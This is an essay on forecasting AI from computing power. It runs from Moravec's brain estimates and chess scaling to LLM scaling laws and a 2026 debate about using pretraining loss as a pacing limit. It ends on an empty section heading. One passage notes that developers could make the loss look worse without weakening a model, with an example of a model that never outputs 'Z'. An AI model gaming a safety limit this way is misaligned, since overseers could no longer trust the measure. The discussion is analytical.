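# Forecasting AI from Computing Power: What the Predictions of the 1980s and 1990s Teach Today's Forecasters

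## How a hardware-based forecast works, and who made them in the 1980s and 1990s

A compute forecast uses the growth of computing power to predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some ability. Such forecasts go back at least to the 1970s and became common in the next two decades. The Japanese government planned a generation of reasoning computers, and the US Department of Defense paid for machines with thousands of processors. Roboticists and futurists estimated how much computing the human brain does and calculated the year in which a computer would match it. Today's forecasters usually start from the computing that companies spend on training large AI models. The arithmetic has changed less than the machines have, so the old predictions are a useful test of the method. Some of the projects failed, some of the hardware projections held up well, and at least one major forecast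 from 2020 expected progress too late.

### Requirement, supply and date

The forecaster begins with a requirement, R, which is the amount of computing that the target ability needs. Against it stands the supply, S(t), the amount of computing that a given sum of money will buy in year t. The forecast date is the year in which S(t) reaches R, plus a lag, L, if programmers will need more time once the hardware exists. When supply doubles every D years, the calculation fits on one line:

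date = today + D × log₂(R ÷ S(today)) + L

The fraction is the gap between the computing needed and the computing available now, and the logarithm counts the doublings that close it.

The usual measure of computer speed in the 1980s and 1990s was MIPS, or million instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. Suppose, using round numbers, that a machine at the time of the forecast runs at 1,000 MIPS, that the target ability needs 100 million MIPS, and that the speed available for a fixed price doubles every 18 months. Speed then has to grow 100,000-fold. Sixteen doublings multiply it by 65,536 and seventeen by 131,072, so the growth takes about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years.

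If the forecaster gets R wrong by a factor of ten, the predicted date moves by only about five years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. To show how large a factor of ten is, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) compared walking at four miles an hour with driving at forty and flying at four hundred.

The numbers in this example are close to real ones. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the whole human brain at 100 million MIPS by scaling up from the retina. He also gave doubling times for three periods of computing history, and each yields a different wait for the same 100,000-fold gap.

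| Doubling time | Period in which Moravec found it | Wait for a 100,000-fold gap | Delay if R is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Decades after the Second World War | 33 years | 6.6 years |
| 18 months | 1980s | 25 years | 5 years |
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 17 years | 3.3 years |

The method's main attraction is that a large error in R moves the forecast date by relatively little. Nobody in the 1990s knew within a factor of a thousand what a brain computes, yet a forecaster could still offer a date. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge reported in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a minority at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, and that computers might therefore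 be ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubles every 18 months, gaps of three and ten orders of magnitude take about 15 and 50 years to close. A ten-million-fold disagreement about the brain thus becomes a 35-year disagreement about the date, which is still too wide to be much help to anyone who has to plan for one date or the other.

An error in the doubling time D, however, multiplies the whole wait, and over a long gap it can throw off the forecast more than a bad brain estimate. Raising D from 12 months to 24 in the table adds about 17 years, slightly more than a thousandfold error in R adds with an 18-month doubling time.

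### An early case, worked through

Moravec had already run this calculation in the 1970s, as a graduate student at Stanford. Major AI laboratories then typically used the PDP-10, which ran at somewhat under 1 MIPS. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) concluded that it had about a millionth of the computing power of the human nervous system.

Moravec estimated that about $1,000 would buy, in bulk, a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so $1 million would buy a thousand of them. Human equivalence required a million, a thousand times as many. He expected cheap microprocessors to cut the cost of computing by a factor of 100 in the next five years and by another factor of ten in the five after that, a thousandfold drop in total. He therefore predicted that $1 million would buy human-equivalent power in ten years, around 1986.

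The long-run trend in Moravec's data was a tenfold fall in the price of computing every five years, which is almost exactly a doubling of computing power per dollar every 18 months. At that rate, closing a thousandfold gap takes 15 years. The forecast brought the date forward by five years by assuming an extra factor of ten from what the essay describes as a coming explosion in processors.

Every supply figure also depends on a price, even if the forecaster doesn't state it. Moravec noted in 1998 that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars already did a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the brain estimate, and that their successors would pass it in ten years. The forecast was still for the 2020s, because Moravec thought nobody would use such a machine to imitate one person and that the sensible threshold was a "brain" costing about $1,000. The brain estimate is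 the same in both cases, but lowering the budget a hundredfold delays the date as much as raising the estimate a hundredfold would.

### The lag for software

A hardware curve does not determine L. Moravec's early plan came close to setting L at zero. As Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, researchers were to evolve the programs on the computer as it grew. Vinge was more cautious, arguing that if devising the software involved many false starts, intelligent machines would arrive only after the hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. (Vinge also mentioned the opposite possibility, a mind that runs slowly on weaker hardware, but thought it far-fetched.) In *The Singularity*, an interview for the online magazine Edge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the arrival of sufficient hardware as widely accepted and the arrival of the software as more controversial.

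A sceptic could therefore accept every number in a forecast and still reject its date. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, had a different objection. By Moravec's account, McCarthy held that existing computers were already powerful enough but the field lacked theory, and joked that supplying it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. On that view, R is below S(today), and L accounts for the whole wait.

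### Units

MIPS suits ordinary programs, but the Japanese planners of the 1980s wanted machines that would reason from stored knowledge, so they measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). Thornburg (1983), in *The Fifth Generation*, a column for home-computer users, equated one inference with one IF/THEN statement, such as "if the temperature is over 400 degrees, turn down the boiler". He put an Apple II at about 100 LIPS and the big computers of 1983 at no more than 100,000. *Logical Inferences Per Second*, a University of Washington teaching slide, defines an inference more strictly as one successful unification, the step in which a program makes two logical expressions match by filling in their blanks.

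Scientific computing and nearly all of today's AI measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is an amount, like litres of water. The number of FLOP a machine does per second is written FLOP/s, which is a rate, like litres per minute. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, so any comparison of a 1998 figure in MIPS with a modern one in FLOP/s is rough.

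The distinction between amount and rate matters because an AI model has two different computing requirements. Training compute is the total number of operations developers use to make the model. Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to use it afterwards. A computer at Moravec's 100 million MIPS does 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ over a year of continuous work. A forecaster who confuses these two numbers will be wrong by seven orders of magnitude.

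Forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s mostly concerned running compute, the speed a machine needs to do what a brain does from moment to moment. Moravec also considered learning. His 1998 article describes large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times more powerful than anything that fits inside a robot, which would learn from big sets of examples. Makers would then copy the finished programs into many robots with modest processors. But the main requirement was still the speed of one brain, while the most-discussed forecasts of the 2020s estimate the compute needed for learning.

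A forecast can also derive its computing requirement from an existing program instead of from the brain. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, wanted a vehicle that could drive itself cross-country. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) started from a university robot that could steer down a corridor but needed 15 minutes of computing for each metre. Moving at walking pace would require computing about a thousand times faster, and crossing open terrain at higher speeds would require still more. The一plan set the long-range requirement for the vehicle's vision at a trillion operations per second. An estimate like this is based on a program that already works, though badly, rather than on an analogy with the brain, but it covers only one task.

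### Where the supply comes from

The most familiar source of growth is Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, usually given as about two years. Forecasters need price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, which can grow at a different rate from the number of components. Moravec's chart of price-performance starts in 1900 with mechanical calculators, about six decades before the first chips. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil likewise described Moore's law as one trend that had followed four earlier ones.

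Kurzweil also assumed that computing per dollar would double faster and faster. In the interview, he said it had grown a billionfold since his student days at MIT in the 1960s and would do so again in the next 25 years. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings. The first 30 took roughly four decades, or about 16 months each, and the next 30 would have to take ten months each. Moravec's shrinking doubling times are a milder version of the same assumption. Converting a supply projection into a doubling time and comparing that with past doubling times shows how bold the projection is.

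A second source of growth is using more processors at once. In a massively parallel machine, thousands of processors work on one problem at the same time. DARPA's plans all but required such a machine. Affordable computers did fewer than 100 million operations per second, at least 10,000 times too few for the vehicle, and the planners expected conventional designs to gain at most 20 to 30 per cent in speed a year. At that rate the gap would take 35 to 50 years to close, but their schedule for machine vision ran to 1992. It was then largely an open question whether programs could make good use of thousands of processors.

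### Who made the forecasts

The individuals, companies and governments in the following list all believed that a shortage of computing power held AI back and that more of it, suitably arranged, would advance the field. Not all of them published a date for machine intelligence. Those who did were mostly individuals, while the governments and companies set targets and spent money.

- 1976: Moravec's first essay, with human-equivalent power for $1 million in ten years.
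- 1982: Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a programme to build parallel computers for reasoning, which ran until 1992 and cost about ¥54 billion according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Thornburg reported a target of up to a billion LIPS, 10,000 times the speed of the big machines of the day.
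- 1982: Danny Hillis of MIT co-founded Thinking Machines, by the date in the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*. Its first computer took the brain as its model and linked up to 65,536 very simple processors.
- 1983: DARPA launched Strategic Computing, with a budget of roughly $600 million for the first five years. The defence-policy site War on the Rocks puts spending over the decade to 1993 at more than $1 billion.
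- 1988: Moravec's book *Mind Children* raised the requirement to 10 trillion operations per second, ten times the figure of the 1970s, and expected a $10,000 computer to supply them by about 2020 or 2030.
- 1993: Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely" on the hardware trend, and added that it would be a surprise before 2005 or after 2030. Stating both ends of a range was unusual, and it makes the forecast easier to score than most.
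- 1998: Moravec raised the requirement tenfold again, to the 100 million MIPS of the worked example, and forecast that home computers would reach it before 2030.
- 1999: Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* brought the argument to a large popular audience. In the Edge interview Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second, some 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much in about twenty years.

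Moravec appears three times to show how he revised his forecast. Between the 1970s and 1998, his estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold, which alone delays the predicted date by ten years at the 18-month doubling pace. Over the same period, the budget he assumed fell from $1 million to $1,000, which adds another fifteen years. Much of the change in his dates therefore came from a different assumption about who would buy the computer.

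### The successors

The best-known recent forecast of this type is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), roughly meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to the researcher Rose Hadshar's summary, the report modelled the probability that the necessary computing would be attainable in a given year. It still uses R and S(t), but each is now a spread of possible values instead of a single number. R is the amount of compute needed for training, which Cotra derived from several quantities in biology. Cotra also set aside a 10% probability that all the biological estimates are far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

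Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the approach in 2023. His paper *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* treats AI ability as rising continuously with training compute and better algorithms. It estimates that going from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them would take about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and put it online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where visitors can enter their own parameters.

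The forecasts of the 1990s mostly left out algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed ability. It lowers the requirement R while the supply S(t) grows, so the two meet sooner. If R halves every 18 months while S(t) doubles every 18 months, the 25-year wait in the worked example drops to about twelve and a half years.

Other forecasters measure what AI systems can do instead of estimating R in operations. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. The forecasters then extend the trend to the task length they care about. This method replaces the brain estimate with a judgement about which task length to use as the target. It still needs an assumption about growth, because the trend continues only if whatever drives it continues, and computing power is a large part of that.

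Anyone who fills in the template, in 1976 or now, has to answer these questions:

1. Does more computing bring more ability? If it does not, the year in which S(t) reaches R is a fact about computers and nothing else.
2. Which measure of computing tracks the work that the target ability involves?
3. How much of it does that ability need?
4. What will computing cost, and who will pay for it?
5. How much of a machine's rated speed can real programs use?
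6. How fast do better methods bring the requirement down?
7. What date follows, and how wide a range belongs around it?

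## Testing whether more computing power brings more ability

Moravec and McCarthy disagreed in writing about the first of these questions in May 1976. In the essay on raw power, Moravec blamed AI's disappointing progress on a millionfold shortage of computing power and drew an analogy with flight. Birds and insects show that flight is possible, but an aircraft with too little power for its weight, such as Samuel Langley's steam-driven machines, is very hard to get into the air. With enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can then refine the wings by experiment. Moravec thought AI researchers were working in the wrong order. They knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems, which work by trying a huge number of possibilities, but their machines were too slow to run them, so they spent their time looking for methods that needed less computing and might not exist.

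McCarthy answered within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). The reply is more hedged than Moravec's later anecdote about Newtons and Einsteins suggests. McCarthy saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power of the day, though Moravec had asked for only a million times. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the increase Moravec wanted.

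McCarthy called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and proposed a test. If a brute-force solution to vision existed, he argued, somebody should be able to demonstrate it, even if it ran slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, just under two days, to process one large picture as fully as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would take only about nine hours.

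This is a good objection, because a slow computer can still run a correct program. But Moravec also argued that slow computers hold back research. Researchers usually have to try many wrong programs before they find the correct one, and at two days per picture, a researcher gets about 200 tries a year.

Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the two positions:

- Run one program on faster and faster machines. Moravec would expect it to keep improving. If ideas are the bottleneck, the gains should soon dry up.
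- Run later programs on weak machines. If McCarthy was right about the computers of 1976, better programs should reach the same ability with far less computing.
- Compare the parts of AI that had large computers with the parts that did not.

### The thirty years at 1 MIPS

By the 1990s sceptics had a seemingly strong argument against Moravec. Computers had improved enormously since 1960 but AI had not, so a lack of computing power could hardly be what was holding AI back. Moravec replied in the 1998 article that AI researchers had never had access to the extra power. General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

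| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The price of 1 MIPS fell more than a thousandfold, and AI researchers used the whole gain to get cheaper machines and more of them, rather than more powerful ones. Moravec attributed this mainly to tight budgets, as military funding shrank and the number of research groups grew. But he also blamed habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough. McCarthy held a similar opinion, so the belief that hardware didn't matter may have helped keep researchers on low-powered machines.

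If Moravec's figures are right, the sceptics' argument fails, because the computers that improved were not the ones that ran AI programs. The claim that a lack of power caused the slow progress is harder to establish. The power available to AI programs barely changed for thirty years, so that period can't show whether more power would have sped up progress. A shortage of ideas would have produced the same slow progress.

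The 1990s are more informative. The power available to individual AI programs reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and Moravec listed the advances that accompanied this growth: programs that read text and recognised speech, and robots that drove cross-country. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, so probably no one would have attempted it.

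The test is hard to interpret because methods changed as computers became faster. In Moravec's account, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters at 10 MIPS, but learned letter shapes from examples above 100 MIPS. Moravec took this as a benefit of power, since learning needs a lot of computing. A defender of McCarthy could argue that learning was the missing idea and the faster machines merely ran it. The history fits both explanations, and I don't see how more examples of the same kind would show which is right.

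Moravec's list also includes a case that supports McCarthy, in which a slow computer could already do the task, only slowly. Programs that pick objects out of a cluttered bin need about 10,000 MIPS to work at a useful speed, but researchers had demonstrated them at 10 MIPS, taking about an hour per attempt.

The remaining test is a comparison between fields. Moravec named a few that had kept their access to the largest machines, among them satellite-image analysis, oil exploration and computer chess. Much of the work on images and oil was secret, but chess was public and had a numerical scale for players' ability, so researchers could measure how much extra computing power improved play.

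### What a faster chess machine gained

A chess program looks ahead by trying each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, then scoring the position at the end of each line. Programmers call one move by one player a ply, and the number of plies is the search depth. Since each position leads to many others, the work multiplies with every extra ply. Good programs skip lines that cannot affect the choice of move, but according to *A short history of computer chess*, searching one ply deeper still requires about five times the speed.

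The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* describes two schools of chess programming that match the sides of the 1976 dispute fairly well. One tried to make programs recognise patterns and form strategies as people do, and the other searched as many positions as possible. In 1977 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs took the brute-force approach further by building Belle, a computer that could only play chess. By 1980 Belle cost about $17,000, and its special circuits examined 160,000 positions a second. The big general-purpose computers of the 1970s had examined about 5,000 positions a second and searched seven plies deep. A thirtyfold gain in speed should add about two plies, and Belle searched eight or nine.

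Thompson then tested the disputed point almost directly. In the late 1970s he had Belle play series of twenty games against a copy that had the same chess knowledge but searched one ply deeper, so only the amount of computing differed. Between three and nine plies, each extra ply added roughly 200 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in a long match. The computer scientist Monty Newborn estimated in the same period that each doubling of speed added about 100 points.

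These measurements made it possible to forecast from computing power using a measured link between power and ability. In the early 1980s, Thompson made what he described as a back-of-the-envelope forecast that a program searching 12 or 13 plies would be of world-championship class. Adding an assumption about how quickly computers get faster gives a date. Searching four plies deeper than Belle, at a factor of five per ply, would require 625 times its speed, or 100 million positions a second. If speed doubled every 18 months from 1980, a program would reach that level in 1994. If it doubled every two years, the date would be about 1999.

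IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, using 256 chess chips descended from Belle's design, and looked ahead 14 plies on average. Thompson's estimate was one or two plies too low, and the predicted dates fall on either side of the actual one. Forecasts based on general optimism were less accurate. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet a group of AI researchers, including McCarthy, that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*.

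However, the rating gain from each doubling of speed did not stay constant. Thompson's longer experiments already showed ratings rising more slowly at greater search depths. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment*, later had the program Fritz 6 play against itself and demonstrated diminishing returns with 95% statistical confidence. *The New Chess World Champion*, an essay written almost 18 years after Kasparov's defeat, put the gain from a doubling at about 30 points, down from about 50 a decade earlier. A straight-line projection of the 1970s rate of 100 points per doubling would by then have overestimated the gain by a factor of more than three.

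Moravec was right that more computing brought more ability in chess, over a very long range and without any new theory of thought. But chess is an unusually favourable case. Its rules are exact and the program can generate every possible future position itself, so a faster computer can look further ahead. A robot that has to understand a kitchen can't find answers by searching this way.

### Deep Blue as evidence about the brain

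Moravec wanted more from Deep Blue than a link between speed and rating. The 1998 article used the match to support its retina-based estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain. Chess programs on ordinary computers spent about 16,000 instructions on each position, so

200 million positions per second × 16,000 instructions = 3.2 trillion instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS.

That is about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec argued that, because brains did not evolve for chess, Kasparov could plausibly apply just one thirtieth of his brain's power to the game. He concluded that the near-even match supported the estimate.

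Deep Blue's match against Kasparov doesn't confirm Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. The figure of one thirtieth comes from dividing Deep Blue's speed, about 3 million MIPS, by the estimate itself. If Moravec had put the brain at a billion MIPS, the efficiency would have come out at about one three-hundredth, which sounds just as plausible for a brain that didn't evolve to play chess. Almost any brain estimate above 3 million MIPS passes this test.

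The conversion also treats the computing power Deep Blue used as the amount that championship chess requires. Later programs needed far less. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the engine Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 3302 while examining 17.5 million positions per move, at 22.5 seconds a move. That is about 780,000 positions a second, roughly 1/250 of Deep Blue's rate. Kasparov's rating during the match was a little over 2800. Ratings from engine and human tournaments are not strictly comparable, but a gap of 500 points allows for a large error. If each position still takes 16,000 instructions, Moravec's conversion now gives about 12,000 MIPS, or one eight-thousandth of a brain. The brain has not changed, so the conversion's result reflects the quality of chess programs.

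McCarthy therefore gets some support from chess as well. Better programs cut the computing power required by a factor of hundreds, although they arrived after brute force had already won. The record doesn't show whether a program like Stockfish could have come first, on the computers of 1976 and without two decades of experiments on faster machines.

### Scaling laws

Most of AI had no equivalent of Thompson's experiment until researchers began to train large language models. Developers train these models to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model processes the first three words, its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability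 it assigns to "chocolate". The average score over a long text is the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

This first stage of training is called pretraining, and its loss falls in a regular way as the model grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential early scaling law for language models in 2020. A common later form, from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is

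L = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by training many small models and fitting the formula to the results. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can work out how best to divide it between a bigger model and more text.

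With a good split, the removable part of the loss shrinks as a power of training compute. If the power were 0.15, for example, ten times the compute would cut the removable loss by about 29%, and each halving would take a hundredfold increase. Returns diminish here too, but a company can use the formula to calculate how fast, and can check the formula on cheap models before paying for an expensive one.

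Moravec had no such formula. It answers the 1976 question for one skill, with the method held fixed and the computing power varied over many orders of magnitude. But that skill is predicting the next token, and AI forecasts are about other abilities.

### From loss to ability

Optimists think the gap between loss and ability doesn't matter much, because better prediction brings everything else with it. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, argued along these lines in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), saying that training a better predictor produces the intelligence and most other techniques only harness it. OpenAI released the losses of its own models alongside the argument, which AI companies rarely do. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022), all tested on OpenAI's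 own code, which the company had kept out of their training.

The differences in loss between models look tiny. According to Pachocki's figures, reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance, GPT-4 40% and the third model 47%. These percentages give no reason to expect new mathematics at 47% rather than at 43% or 60%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

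Academic researchers had run into the same difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the well-established scaling laws for loss with much less conclusive research on specific abilities, some of which seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Part of the trouble is how tests turn probabilities into scores. On a multiple-choice question, a model may raise its probability for the right answer and still get no credit, because a wrong answer is still slightly more probable. Smooth improvement in the probabilities can then look like a long plateau and a jump in the scores.

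A more serious gap appeared in December, when Kaplan, now chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It compared OpenAI's losses with scores for what the finished models could do. In the table below, the losses and Anthropic's scores are Kaplan's figures, taken from oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column gives scores from Epoch AI's capabilities index.

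| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

o3 scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, although the two models have almost the same pretraining loss. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 and added only about seven points. Much of the gain in o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from this later stage of training, in which the model practises on tasks such as mathematics problems and programming, and the training procedure rewards successful attempts.

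Among models that have had similar training after pretraining, those with lower loss still seem to be more able. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher. Neither is a reasoning model, the kind that o1 introduced, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

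Kaplan's objections concerned a narrower proposal. Pachocki had suggested that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out Kaplan's three replies:

- A limit on loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
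- Companies could make the number look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its loss is infinite, though it could be extremely capable.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend.

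A forecaster can mostly ignore the second and third objections as long as no such limit exists, because nobody yet has a reason to make the number look bad. The first applies in full. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. Anyone who had followed only the loss would have reported a long stall during some of the fastest progress in the field's history. (In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply again.)

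The measurements also have simpler problems. Companies test on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two curves but not their levels. The numbers depend on how a model divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

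None of this refutes the idea that more computing brings more ability. Reinforcement learning also uses computing, as does a model that reasons at length before it answers. The mistake is using pretraining loss to measure the effect of all this computing. The scores alone can't show how much of o3's gain came from the added computing and how much from the idea of using it in these ways, which is the same question that was disputed in 1976.

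### Measuring ability directly

Forecasters who distrust loss can track test results instead. The difficulty is that any single test is soon too easy to be useful. Epoch AI's index gets round this by combining many tests, in a way that Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likens to chess ratings. Each model gets one number for its ability, θ. Each test gets a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, which describes how quickly scores rise once models approach that difficulty. The basic relation is an S-shaped curve:

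expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Because models have been run on overlapping sets of tests, a statistical fit can place GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on one scale even if few tests suit both. Epoch AI then rescales the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

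METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. As Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), it collects software tasks and finds or estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. A later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three measures had accelerated: the index, the time horizon and a composite of mathematics tests. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models.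 The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Epoch AI also warns that the measures on which progress did accelerate cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models intensively. The acceleration may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

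*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the intervals on Epoch AI's index depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. If the units are uneven, an acceleration measured in them is unreliable. Test designers also choose their tests with current models in mind, so the index and the time horizon may agree because they share a distortion. I find this a persuasive reason to doubt the exact figures, 90% and 40%, but a weaker reason to doubt the acceleration itself. The same method finds a straight line on WeirdML, so it does not produce an acceleration on every dataset, though WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

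Time horizons are measured in hours, a more natural unit, but they are becoming hard to measure. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, compared with about five hours for the previous leader, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the collection are that long and some of the human completion times are guesses. The title of METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also mentions the difficulty of measurement.

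It is also unclear how far success on test tasks carries over to a job, since real research tasks are messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from capability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam found that this gap grew between June and October. The gap does not refute the trend in the tests, but at two doublings a year, a factor of 33 amounts to about two and a half years, which matters a good deal for forecasts of when research will be automated.

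### What Moravec had to assume

In his 1998 article, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Computing power was water that rose steadily and covered one region after another. He had a few data points, from vision programs and chess machines, on how much computing power an ability required, and he had to assume the amounts for abilities that computers had not yet matched.

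Today's forecasters can estimate how much a given increase in training compute will improve a model's predictions, often before they train the large model. They can also measure how fast ability is rising on a common scale and notice within months when the rate changes. Some combine these measurements. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for example, tests forecasts that use training compute or release date to predict a general capability score, then use that score to predict results on a particular test. Each step relies on an observed relationship that later models can contradict, unlike Moravec's efficiency figure for Kasparov, which no result could have shown to be wrong.

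Forecasters still have to assume which index score, or which time horizon at which reliability, amounts to the ability they are predicting, because the trend line does not determine it. A task length is at least easier to check against actual work than an estimate of the brain's computing power.

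## Choosing a measure of computing: Japan's Fifth Generation project

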